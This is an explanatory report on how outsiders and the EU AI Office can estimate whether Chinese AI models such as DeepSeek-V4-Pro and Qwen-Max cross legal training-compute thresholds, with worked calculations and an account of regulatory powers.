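# Judging whether foreign AI models with undisclosed training compute cross legal thresholds

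## What the thresholds count and how outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose additional safety and reporting duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

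Only the developer sees how much compute a training run used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari also found that no authority has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every large training run. When a company abroad publishes no figure, or one that others doubt, outsiders have to estimate the compute.

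A language model consists mostly of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers also called weights. Its training text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model works through trillions of tokens, predicting each next one, while software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In the later stages, called post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, where the model produces many answers and the software reinforces whatever led to the good ones. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which have their parameters in separate blocks and pass each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters and are often a small share of the total. Inference is running the finished model for its users, and none of the threshold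 regimes that Ansari surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to it.

### Where the lines are and whom they bind

The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in a separate class with the heaviest duties. As of 27 July 2026, the law still presumed that a model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change this threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among that year's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

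California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU has no revenue test, so a young company with hardly any sales can come under its strictest rules.

In all three places, a foreign developer comes under the law when it offers its model there. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a Chinese company becomes a "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market, when it first makes the model available in the EU. It can do this through a programming interface, a web chatbot, a phone app or a download from a public repository. If the company supplies the model only to a firm outside Europe, and that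 firm builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the company is still the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from much of the Act's paperwork and need not appoint a representative in the EU, but they lose those exemptions once a model enters the systemic-risk class. Whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold therefore matters more for a Chinese lab that publishes its weights than for a company selling a closed model.

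Like regulators and researchers, European firms that modify someone else's model need such estimates. As a rule of thumb, a firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. The Commission generally treats a text-generating model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

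### What goes into the total

Under Recital 111 of the Act, published on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the cumulative total covers computation used in activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation (having a model write training material) and fine-tuning. By contrast, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that US Executive Order 14110, which set a 10^26 reporting threshold until it was revoked in January 2025, left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

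The European Commission turned the recital into working rules in its guidelines. These don't bind providers or the courts, but the Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act according to them. By default, a provider counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | In the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
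| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer then throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Earlier training of existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training the "teacher" in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
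| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

How much of the compute behind another developer's model counts toward the total depends on how that model is used. Suppose a developer downloads an open model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and trains it further with 3 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If the developer instead trains a new model on the old one's outputs, the 8 × 10^24 doesn't count, but the compute used to generate those outputs does, unless they are public. If the outputs come from a rival's closed model, the developer can't measure the compute used to generate them, because the model ran on the rival's machines.

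*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a narrower count. By its own principle, it would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, because such data passes between training runs as easily as human text and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it, though it concedes that Recital 111 lists synthetic data. For a model assembled from several trained ones, it would count only the largest component, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. The Commission chose the broader count in both cases, though it exempts public synthetic data because of much the same difficulty in telling texts apart.

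The European Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method, so long as they believe the true value is within 30% of the figure they report. They must write down their assumptions. They should also make a first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, because a company reserving thousands of chips for months knows roughly how much compute it will use.

### Counting operations

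Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database of notable AI models. Its *Estimation* explains how staff estimate compute when developers don't disclose it. The Commission also suggests two of these methods to providers. The third uses test scores and is for cases where almost nothing else is public.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. As a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence the formula:

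training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Text counts each time the developer trains a model on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an anonymous model was trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, which the Commission counts as 10 trillion tokens.

If a developer trained a model with 800 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens, the formula would give 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the EU line. Using all 800 billion parameters would give 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model far above the line. This mistake is easy to make because the short formula in the Commission's guidelines uses total parameters, but the Commission offers that formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is active.

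The rule is fairly accurate given how crude it is. Erben and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that accounted for the length of the training texts. They would want a more detailed formula if developers began training mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

The inputs are the least certain part of the estimate. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, and the configuration files show how many experts each token passes through. For a closed model, outsiders have to guess even these numbers. They can't determine the number of training tokens from the weights, so they have to rely on the developer's word. If they know the parameter count, they can still work out how many tokens it would take to cross the threshold. The invented model would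 reach 10^25 FLOP at about 33 trillion tokens, so the question is whether the developer used more than that. This is quite possible, since two of the small models in the Commission's examples, with 600 million and 1.7 billion parameters, were each trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The compute used for synthetic data is even harder to estimate. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it. But the EU total also includes the compute used to generate samples that the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. If the generating model is as large as the one being trained, generation takes 20 FLOP per active parameter for each token kept, compared with 6 to train on it once. An outsider who applies the formula to the training set would then count less than a quarter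 of the compute used for that part of the data.

### Counting chips and hours

The second method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed which the training run achieves, and it is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60%. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model whose developer reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

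An analyst using this method needs to know the chip type and the chip-hours, neither of which can be found in a downloaded model. The analyst also needs to know which number format the chips used. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, but chips run faster on shorter numbers. An Nvidia H100 does close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. If the developer of the invented model reports 4.2 million H100-hours, 16-bit training at 40% utilisation comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.5 to 7.5 × 10^24 across the usual utilisation range of 30 to 50%. Training with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

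The hardware method counts all the computation the chips did, including reinforcement learning and other stages that are hard to count token by token. This is a major advantage, but it can also be a drawback because chip-hours don't show how much of that computation the EU counts.

When a developer publishes both kinds of data, an outsider can compare them, which is why Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates. Dividing the operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed gives the implied utilisation. For the invented model, 4.2 million hours implies a believable 40%. A claim of one million hours would imply about 170%, which is impossible, so either the hours or the tokens would have to be wrong. The check catches careless errors and clumsy lies, but not a developer who shrinks both figures in proportion, since the developer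 supplies both.

### Reading compute off test scores

When a developer discloses neither tokens nor hardware, outsiders have to estimate compute from the model's performance. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding) for models whose training compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It tests the fit by leaving out some of the known results and checking that the estimates stay reasonable. It then combines the result with anything else it knows about the developer's resources, such as how many chips the company could have had.

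This method requires only access to the model or published scores, but it relies on an assumption about efficiency. The curve shows how much compute a typical model in the reference group would have needed for that score. A developer with better data or a more efficient design needs less, so the estimate comes out too high by about the factor saved. If a developer three times as efficient as the reference group trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the method will give about 1.2 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Distillation also makes the estimate too high, because part of the student model's score comes from compute spent training the teacher, which the EU leaves out of the student's total.

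Epoch AI's remedy is to fit the curves only to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. This helps only partly, because outsiders don't know how efficient an undisclosed training run was. The curves also flatten near the top, where a difference of a point or two in the score can correspond to a large difference in compute.

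Erben and colleagues suggest using the method to trigger investigations of models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That seems the right use for it. An honest developer with a real efficiency gain would trigger an investigation just as surely as one that had under-reported its compute, so investigators would still need other evidence.

### How wide the error is

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels, each standing for a 90% confidence interval. The interval extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. An estimate settles whether a model crosses the EU threshold only if the whole interval lies on one side of 10^25 FLOP. The cut-offs for each label are therefore 10^25 divided by its factor and 10^25 multiplied by it.

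| Epoch AI's label | Typical case | Model is below the line if the estimate is under | Model is above the line if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (3-fold) | The developer reports the details, or only utilisation is a guess | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely (10-fold) | Something more is missing, such as the number format | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Speculative (31-fold) | Training time and hardware are themselves guesses | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

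Even with the best label, an estimate anywhere in the ninefold range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 is too uncertain to show whether a model crossed 10^25. The invented model, at 6 × 10^24, falls in this range. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (an assumption, since Epoch AI doesn't specify the shape), the chance that its true figure exceeds 10^25 is about 22%. That is high enough to justify asking the developer questions, but much too low to support a finding against it. The label reflects the least certain of three figures (compute, parameter count and dataset size), so the compute estimate is sometimes more certain than its label suggests.

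A provider working to the Commission's 30% margin also has a grey zone, but it is narrow, from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's main compute figure is likely to be too low for comparison with the EU's 10^25 threshold, and its confidence labels don't account for the difference. The EU counts both fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column and its method has no step for synthetic data generation. For example, an estimate of 3 × 10^24 labeled "confident", with a threefold margin of error, has an upper end of 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If fine-tuning and data generation added 50%, the total would be 4.5 × 10^24 and the upper end would be 1.35 × 10^25, which is above it.

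## Applying the methods to DeepSeek and to closed Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights, became famous in January 2025 for how little it seemed to have spent on training. It's the easiest Chinese developer to check, because for one model it published both the token count and the chip-hours. For a later model it published only the token count, and for some of its rivals' models outsiders have neither figure.

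### DeepSeek-V3: a published figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
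| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The dollar column is just the hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so it adds no evidence about compute.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The operation count is therefore 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI article, puts the H800's 16-bit peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, the chips would have done 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the pre-training hours, so the implied utilisation is about 35%, or 33% if the later stages' hours are included. That is typical of a large run, so the published token count and chip-hours support each other.

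To reach 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, or a little over three times the chip-hours. On the cluster of 2,048 chips it describes, pre-training would have lasted about five and a half months instead of under two.

The hardware check is less strict than it looks, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. If it had used only 16-bit numbers, the reported 2.788 million hours could not have reached 10^25 FLOP, since even an impossible 100% utilisation gives 9.9 × 10^24. Denain and Wu use an 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP per second, about one and a half times the 16-bit figure, but they also say that the H800 matches the H100's peak speed, which would make it about double. The reported hours could therefore contain 10^25 FLOP at a utilisation of 66% with the first peak or 50% with the second. The 50% figure is at the top of Epoch AI's usual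 range, so it is conceivable, but DeepSeek would have had to run an unusually efficient cluster and also hide two-thirds of its tokens.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3's base model, mainly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that this stage took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. The GPU-hours reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) imply much less. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1, and it used another 5,000 GPU-hours to make fine-tuning data. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, 5% of V3's total, and would yield only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP even at full 16-bit speed. Reinforcement learning runs far below full speed because the model spends much of the time generating answers. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for it, the stage would have taken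 between 1 and 3% of V3's pre-training compute.

Even with Epoch AI's higher figure, R1's total is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's threefold uncertainty band extends to 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25, so this estimate alone doesn't settle whether R1 crosses it. But the estimates from DeepSeek's reported token count and GPU hours agree, which supports concluding that V3 and R1 are below the threshold unless DeepSeek understated both figures.

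### Which disputes bear on the threshold

Most of the dispute over V3 is about money. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on hardware was many times the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3. DeepSeek says its figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. But the EU's compute count also excludes exploratory research, so even if the critics are right about the cost of developing V3, that doesn't bring the model closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

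Denain and Wu show that a final training run can account for a small share of a developer's research compute spending. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed research compute spending of $141 million and $216 million, respectively, over roughly a year. Denain and Wu compared these sums with the estimated cost of training the models the companies released. Final runs took 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. If DeepSeek's share was between 9.6% and 22.6%, a final run of $5.6 million would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of research compute spending, so a total in that range would not suggest a hidden run.

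These shares are rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute, and Denain and Wu's 90% range for that model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. The shares are also of dollars spent, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Some of the remaining spending went to synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is private, so an outsider can't exclude the whole research budget.

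Claims that DeepSeek has more or better chips than it admits are only indirect evidence about whether a model crosses the threshold, because owning chips doesn't show what they were used for. A model with 37 billion active parameters, such as V3, needs 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP on any hardware. A secret cluster would therefore matter for V3 only if DeepSeek's reported token count were also false.

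Distillation is a harder case. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint cybersecurity advisory calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models.

This could affect the EU total, because the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts even though the teacher's training doesn't. The amounts look small, though. The advisory mentions billions of tokens across all six companies. If DeepSeek alone took 100 billion tokens from a model with 200 billion active parameters (both numbers are deliberately generous guesses), generating them would take 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of V3's total. DeepSeek would have needed about 17 trillion distilled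 tokens to lift V3 over the EU threshold, more than all of V3's pre-training text.

The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1, although they came out months after V3 and R1. The list may refer to later updates of V3 and R1, but then it provides little evidence about the run that cost $5.6 million.

China denies the accusation. A spokesperson for its Ministry of Commerce said it had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that a similar response from the foreign ministry didn't address the allegations against each company. The accusation, if true, would hardly change DeepSeek's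 FLOP total, though it would greatly affect the company's reputation.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: almost exactly on the line

DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, but no compute total, token count or chip-hours. The longer technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), supplies the tokens: "more than 32T" in its summary and 33 trillion for V4-Pro in the section on training. The formula then gives

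6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Another 3.1%, or about one trillion tokens, would take the model over the EU threshold. Rounding in the two published numbers could put the result anywhere from 9.5 to 9.95 × 10^24. (The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10^24 and raises no such question.)

The report's training sections give no chip-hours, so outsiders can't repeat the check they made on V3. They also can't be sure which chip was used, because DeepSeek tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. At V3's efficiency, pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours, a figure a regulator could compare with any answer from DeepSeek. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP appears to stop in mid-2025, before V4-Pro existed.

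With a gap this small, the operations that the short formula misses decide the result. The layer sizes in *DeepSeek-V4* allow rough corrections.

| Correction to the short formula | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Input table that turns tokens into numbers by look-up, without multiplying | −2% |
| Extra module that learns to predict one token further ahead | +3% |
| Attention, the comparison of each token with earlier text | +2 to +6%, more on long texts |
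| Matrix arithmetic in the optimiser, which computes the parameter updates | +1% |
| Corrected pre-training total | 1.01 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP |

Attention is the largest and least certain of these. V4-Pro has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each head works with entries of 512 numbers, so attending to one earlier entry takes about 4 × 128 × 512 ≈ 262,000 FLOP per layer in the forward pass. If every token attended to just the 128 tokens before it in all 61 layers, attention would take 2 billion FLOP per token, or 2% of the 98 billion that the active parameters take. On a full sequence of 4,000 tokens, the length at which training started, the figure is about 6%, even though V4-Pro compresses older text before attending to it.

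DeepSeek later lengthened the sequences to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million tokens. This increases the compute needed, although many layers then attend to only a selection of the earlier text. DeepSeek also packed short documents together and blocked attention between them, which reduces compute. The report doesn't break the 33 trillion tokens down by sequence length, so a more precise figure isn't possible.

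DeepSeek also sometimes had to rewind training when it became unstable, then repeat some steps. Whether the abandoned steps count toward a compute threshold is arguable, since they did not contribute to the final weights.

In post-training, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist versions of the model for mathematics, coding and other fields, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student model. The student generates answers, the teachers score each token, and the student is trained to match them. Under the Commission's rule on distillation, the teachers' training compute does not count toward the student's total. If it did, ten teachers averaging 3 × 10^22 FLOP each would close the 3.1% gap, and R1's reinforcement learning probably took about that much or more.

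For its previous model, V3.2, DeepSeek ran a mixed stage of reinforcement learning on the model itself, which counts toward the compute total. For V4, it replaced that stage with distillation from specialist models, so much of the same kind of work dropped out of the total, which is awkward for the rule. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with merging skills in other ways, and there's no sign that it had the threshold in mind. But another developer could make the same change to stay under the threshold.

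The student's own post-training does count. Generating an answer and training on it takes 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 10 if the teachers' scoring is included, so 600 to 800 billion tokens would close the gap without any of the corrections in the table. DeepSeek has since released a newer version, according to Artificial Analysis' page for the April model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*. If DeepSeek trained the newer version further from the April weights, that version's total is higher still.

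If we take DeepSeek's numbers at face value, V4-Pro is more likely above 10^25 than below it. But this depends on a self-reported token count being right to within a few per cent. If the true count were 31 trillion, the corrected pre-training total would fall below the threshold. The Commission's 30% margin is several times wider than the gap between the estimate and the threshold, so DeepSeek could defend an honest estimate on either side.

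### Closed models: scores, chips and money

Alibaba's largest models, the Qwen-Max line, have mostly been available only as an online service. Alibaba Cloud did disclose that Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, has over a trillion parameters and was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, 46 billion active parameters would be enough to reach 10^25. An outsider who doesn't know the number of active parameters can estimate it from the share that is active in similar models.

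| Model whose active share is borrowed | Active share | Implied compute for Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.1% | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.5% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from the same family | 9.4% | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The last row deserves the most weight because the two models share a developer and a generation, but developers have been making their largest models sparser. Most of the range is above the threshold, though some is below it.

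Even this isn't possible for the later Qwen3.7-Max, because Alibaba disclosed neither its parameter count nor its architecture, training data or methods, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. More is known about its successor, Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the model activates roughly 4% of its parameters. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* gives the total as 2.4 trillion, but warns that the widely repeated figure of 95 billion active parameters is a third-party estimate. If that figure is right, training on 17.5 trillion tokens, about half as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, would be enough to cross the threshold. These figures don't establish the size of Qwen3.7-Max, but they make a small model seem unlikely.

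The remaining method is to estimate compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The estimates were too high for all three Chinese models that Epoch AI lists by name in this trial. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

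The method works less well for newer models. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models, because they raise their scores by computing for longer when they answer. On Epoch AI's combined capability scale, Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with a range of 139.5 to 152.5, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has the same 37 billion active parameters as V3, scored 144.7. These scores are too close to distinguish the two models, although DeepSeek's training compute was probably well below 10^25 FLOP and Qwen3-Max may have used twice that amount.

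Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 has no entry for any Qwen-Max model, and so no confidence level for one. It has 33 entries in all, four of them from Chinese developers:

| Model | Developer | Estimate | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| GLM-4 (0116) | Z.ai | 1.2 × 10^25 | High-precision |
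| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | High-precision |

If "high-precision" corresponds to the threefold band and "low-precision" to the tenfold one, none of the four is certain to be above the threshold. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but could be above it. A model's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is below the threshold, because Epoch AI says its coverage of Chinese models may be worse than its coverage of others.

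A lack of chips or money can sometimes rule out a company having trained such a model. At V3's efficiency, 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.1 million H800-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about five weeks. At the prices and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu consider likely, that would cost between $12 million and $56 million. Using their estimates of the share of spending that goes to final runs, MiniMax spent about $32 million on all its final runs in a year and Z.ai about $27 million, so neither could have trained many models of that size. This reasoning places no such limit on Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses.

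Company accounts may also understate the resources a developer can use. In a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers rely on state investment funds and subsidised compute to sustain heavy losses.

Qwen3.7-Max is probably above 10^25, because Alibaba had already trained a trillion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens and had little reason to make its next flagship smaller. This is an inference from Alibaba's past behavior, not from any measurement of the model.

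## What the EU AI Office can do when a provider is silent

Outside estimates put DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost exactly on the EU threshold and Qwen3.7-Max probably above it, but neither estimate is firm enough to support a legal finding. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask the developers how much training compute they used. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who refuse to answer.

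### Notification

A model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it. The presumption takes effect without a decision, and Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's memo, notes that the duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition. A provider that keeps quiet about a model over the threshold is therefore already breaking the law, but the Commission has to find out.

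A provider must notify the European Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates this, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks can start before training does because developers reserve the computers in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text.

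With its notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may argue, for example, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Quinn Emanuel adds that the Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to include the architecture, the parameter count and the amount of training data.

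A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects the argument, they date from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A developer of open models that notifies the Commission therefore loses the open-source exemptions at least for a while. A developer whose own estimate is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold, has good reason not to revise it.

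Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That should cover DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and the four Chinese models on Epoch AI's list, provided their developers offered them in the EU before the 2025 date. V4-Pro and the recent Qwen-Max models came later, so they don't get the extra time.

### Questions, tests and alerts

If no notification arrives, the Commission can write to the provider under *Article 91* (European Commission) to request the documentation that providers must keep, "or any additional information" it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The letter must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the letter is sent. Lawyers may answer for the provider,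 but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

A useful request would ask for both the token count and the chip-hours, so the AI Office can check one against the other. It would also have to cover reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, which outsiders can see almost nothing of. For V4-Pro, where the short formula leaves a gap of 3%, an answer of "more than 32T" tokens would not be precise enough.

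When a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives a second ground for evaluation, the investigation of systemic risks, but that ground applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class. If the model's class is in dispute, the Commission has to ask for information before evaluating the model.

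Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can then demand access to the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and anything the provider's employees can reach. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the experts do.

None of this reveals how many tokens the model was trained on. An evaluation measures what the model can do, so it is only indirect evidence of compute. The AI Office hardly needs its evaluation power for an open-weight model, since it can download the weights and run its own tests.

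The Commission also has a panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its investigative powers to assess the matter. An alert must state facts and reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. A calculation from published token counts, like the one for V4-Pro, could presumably support an alert.

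Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about concrete risk, but not after an alert that a model seems to meet the conditions for the class. This omission matters little because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. Tips may turn out to be more useful than calculations, because an employee who saw the training logs could settle whether a model crosses the threshold when outsiders can't. Companies that build on a model can also complain, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the duty to notify is in Article 52. A company that suspects hidden compute would therefore have to complain about its consequences, such as missing documentation or safety work.

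### Designation without the provider's figures

To designate a model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, taking into account seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It doesn't have to prove that the model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The table is based on the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition.

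| Annex XIII criterion | What an outsider can measure | What needs the provider's data |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Exact count if the weights are open | The count for a closed model |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Almost nothing | Token count and make-up of the data |
| (c) Training compute, or a combination of cost, time and energy | An estimate, often with a wide error | Chip-hours, tokens, power use |
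| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Visible to anyone who uses the model | Little |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | Most of it, given access to the model | Internal test results |
| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | Rough signs of popularity | The customer list |
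| (g) Number of registered end-users | Rough signs of popularity | Account records |

For an open model, the Commission can establish criteria (a), (d) and most of (e) without the provider's help. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so missing information on one of them need not prevent a decision. The compute criterion is also looser than the presumption, since it accepts cost, training time or energy as substitutes. The Commission can therefore give some weight to an outside compute estimate, alongside the parameter count and test results, even if the estimate's error is too wide to settle whether the presumption applies.

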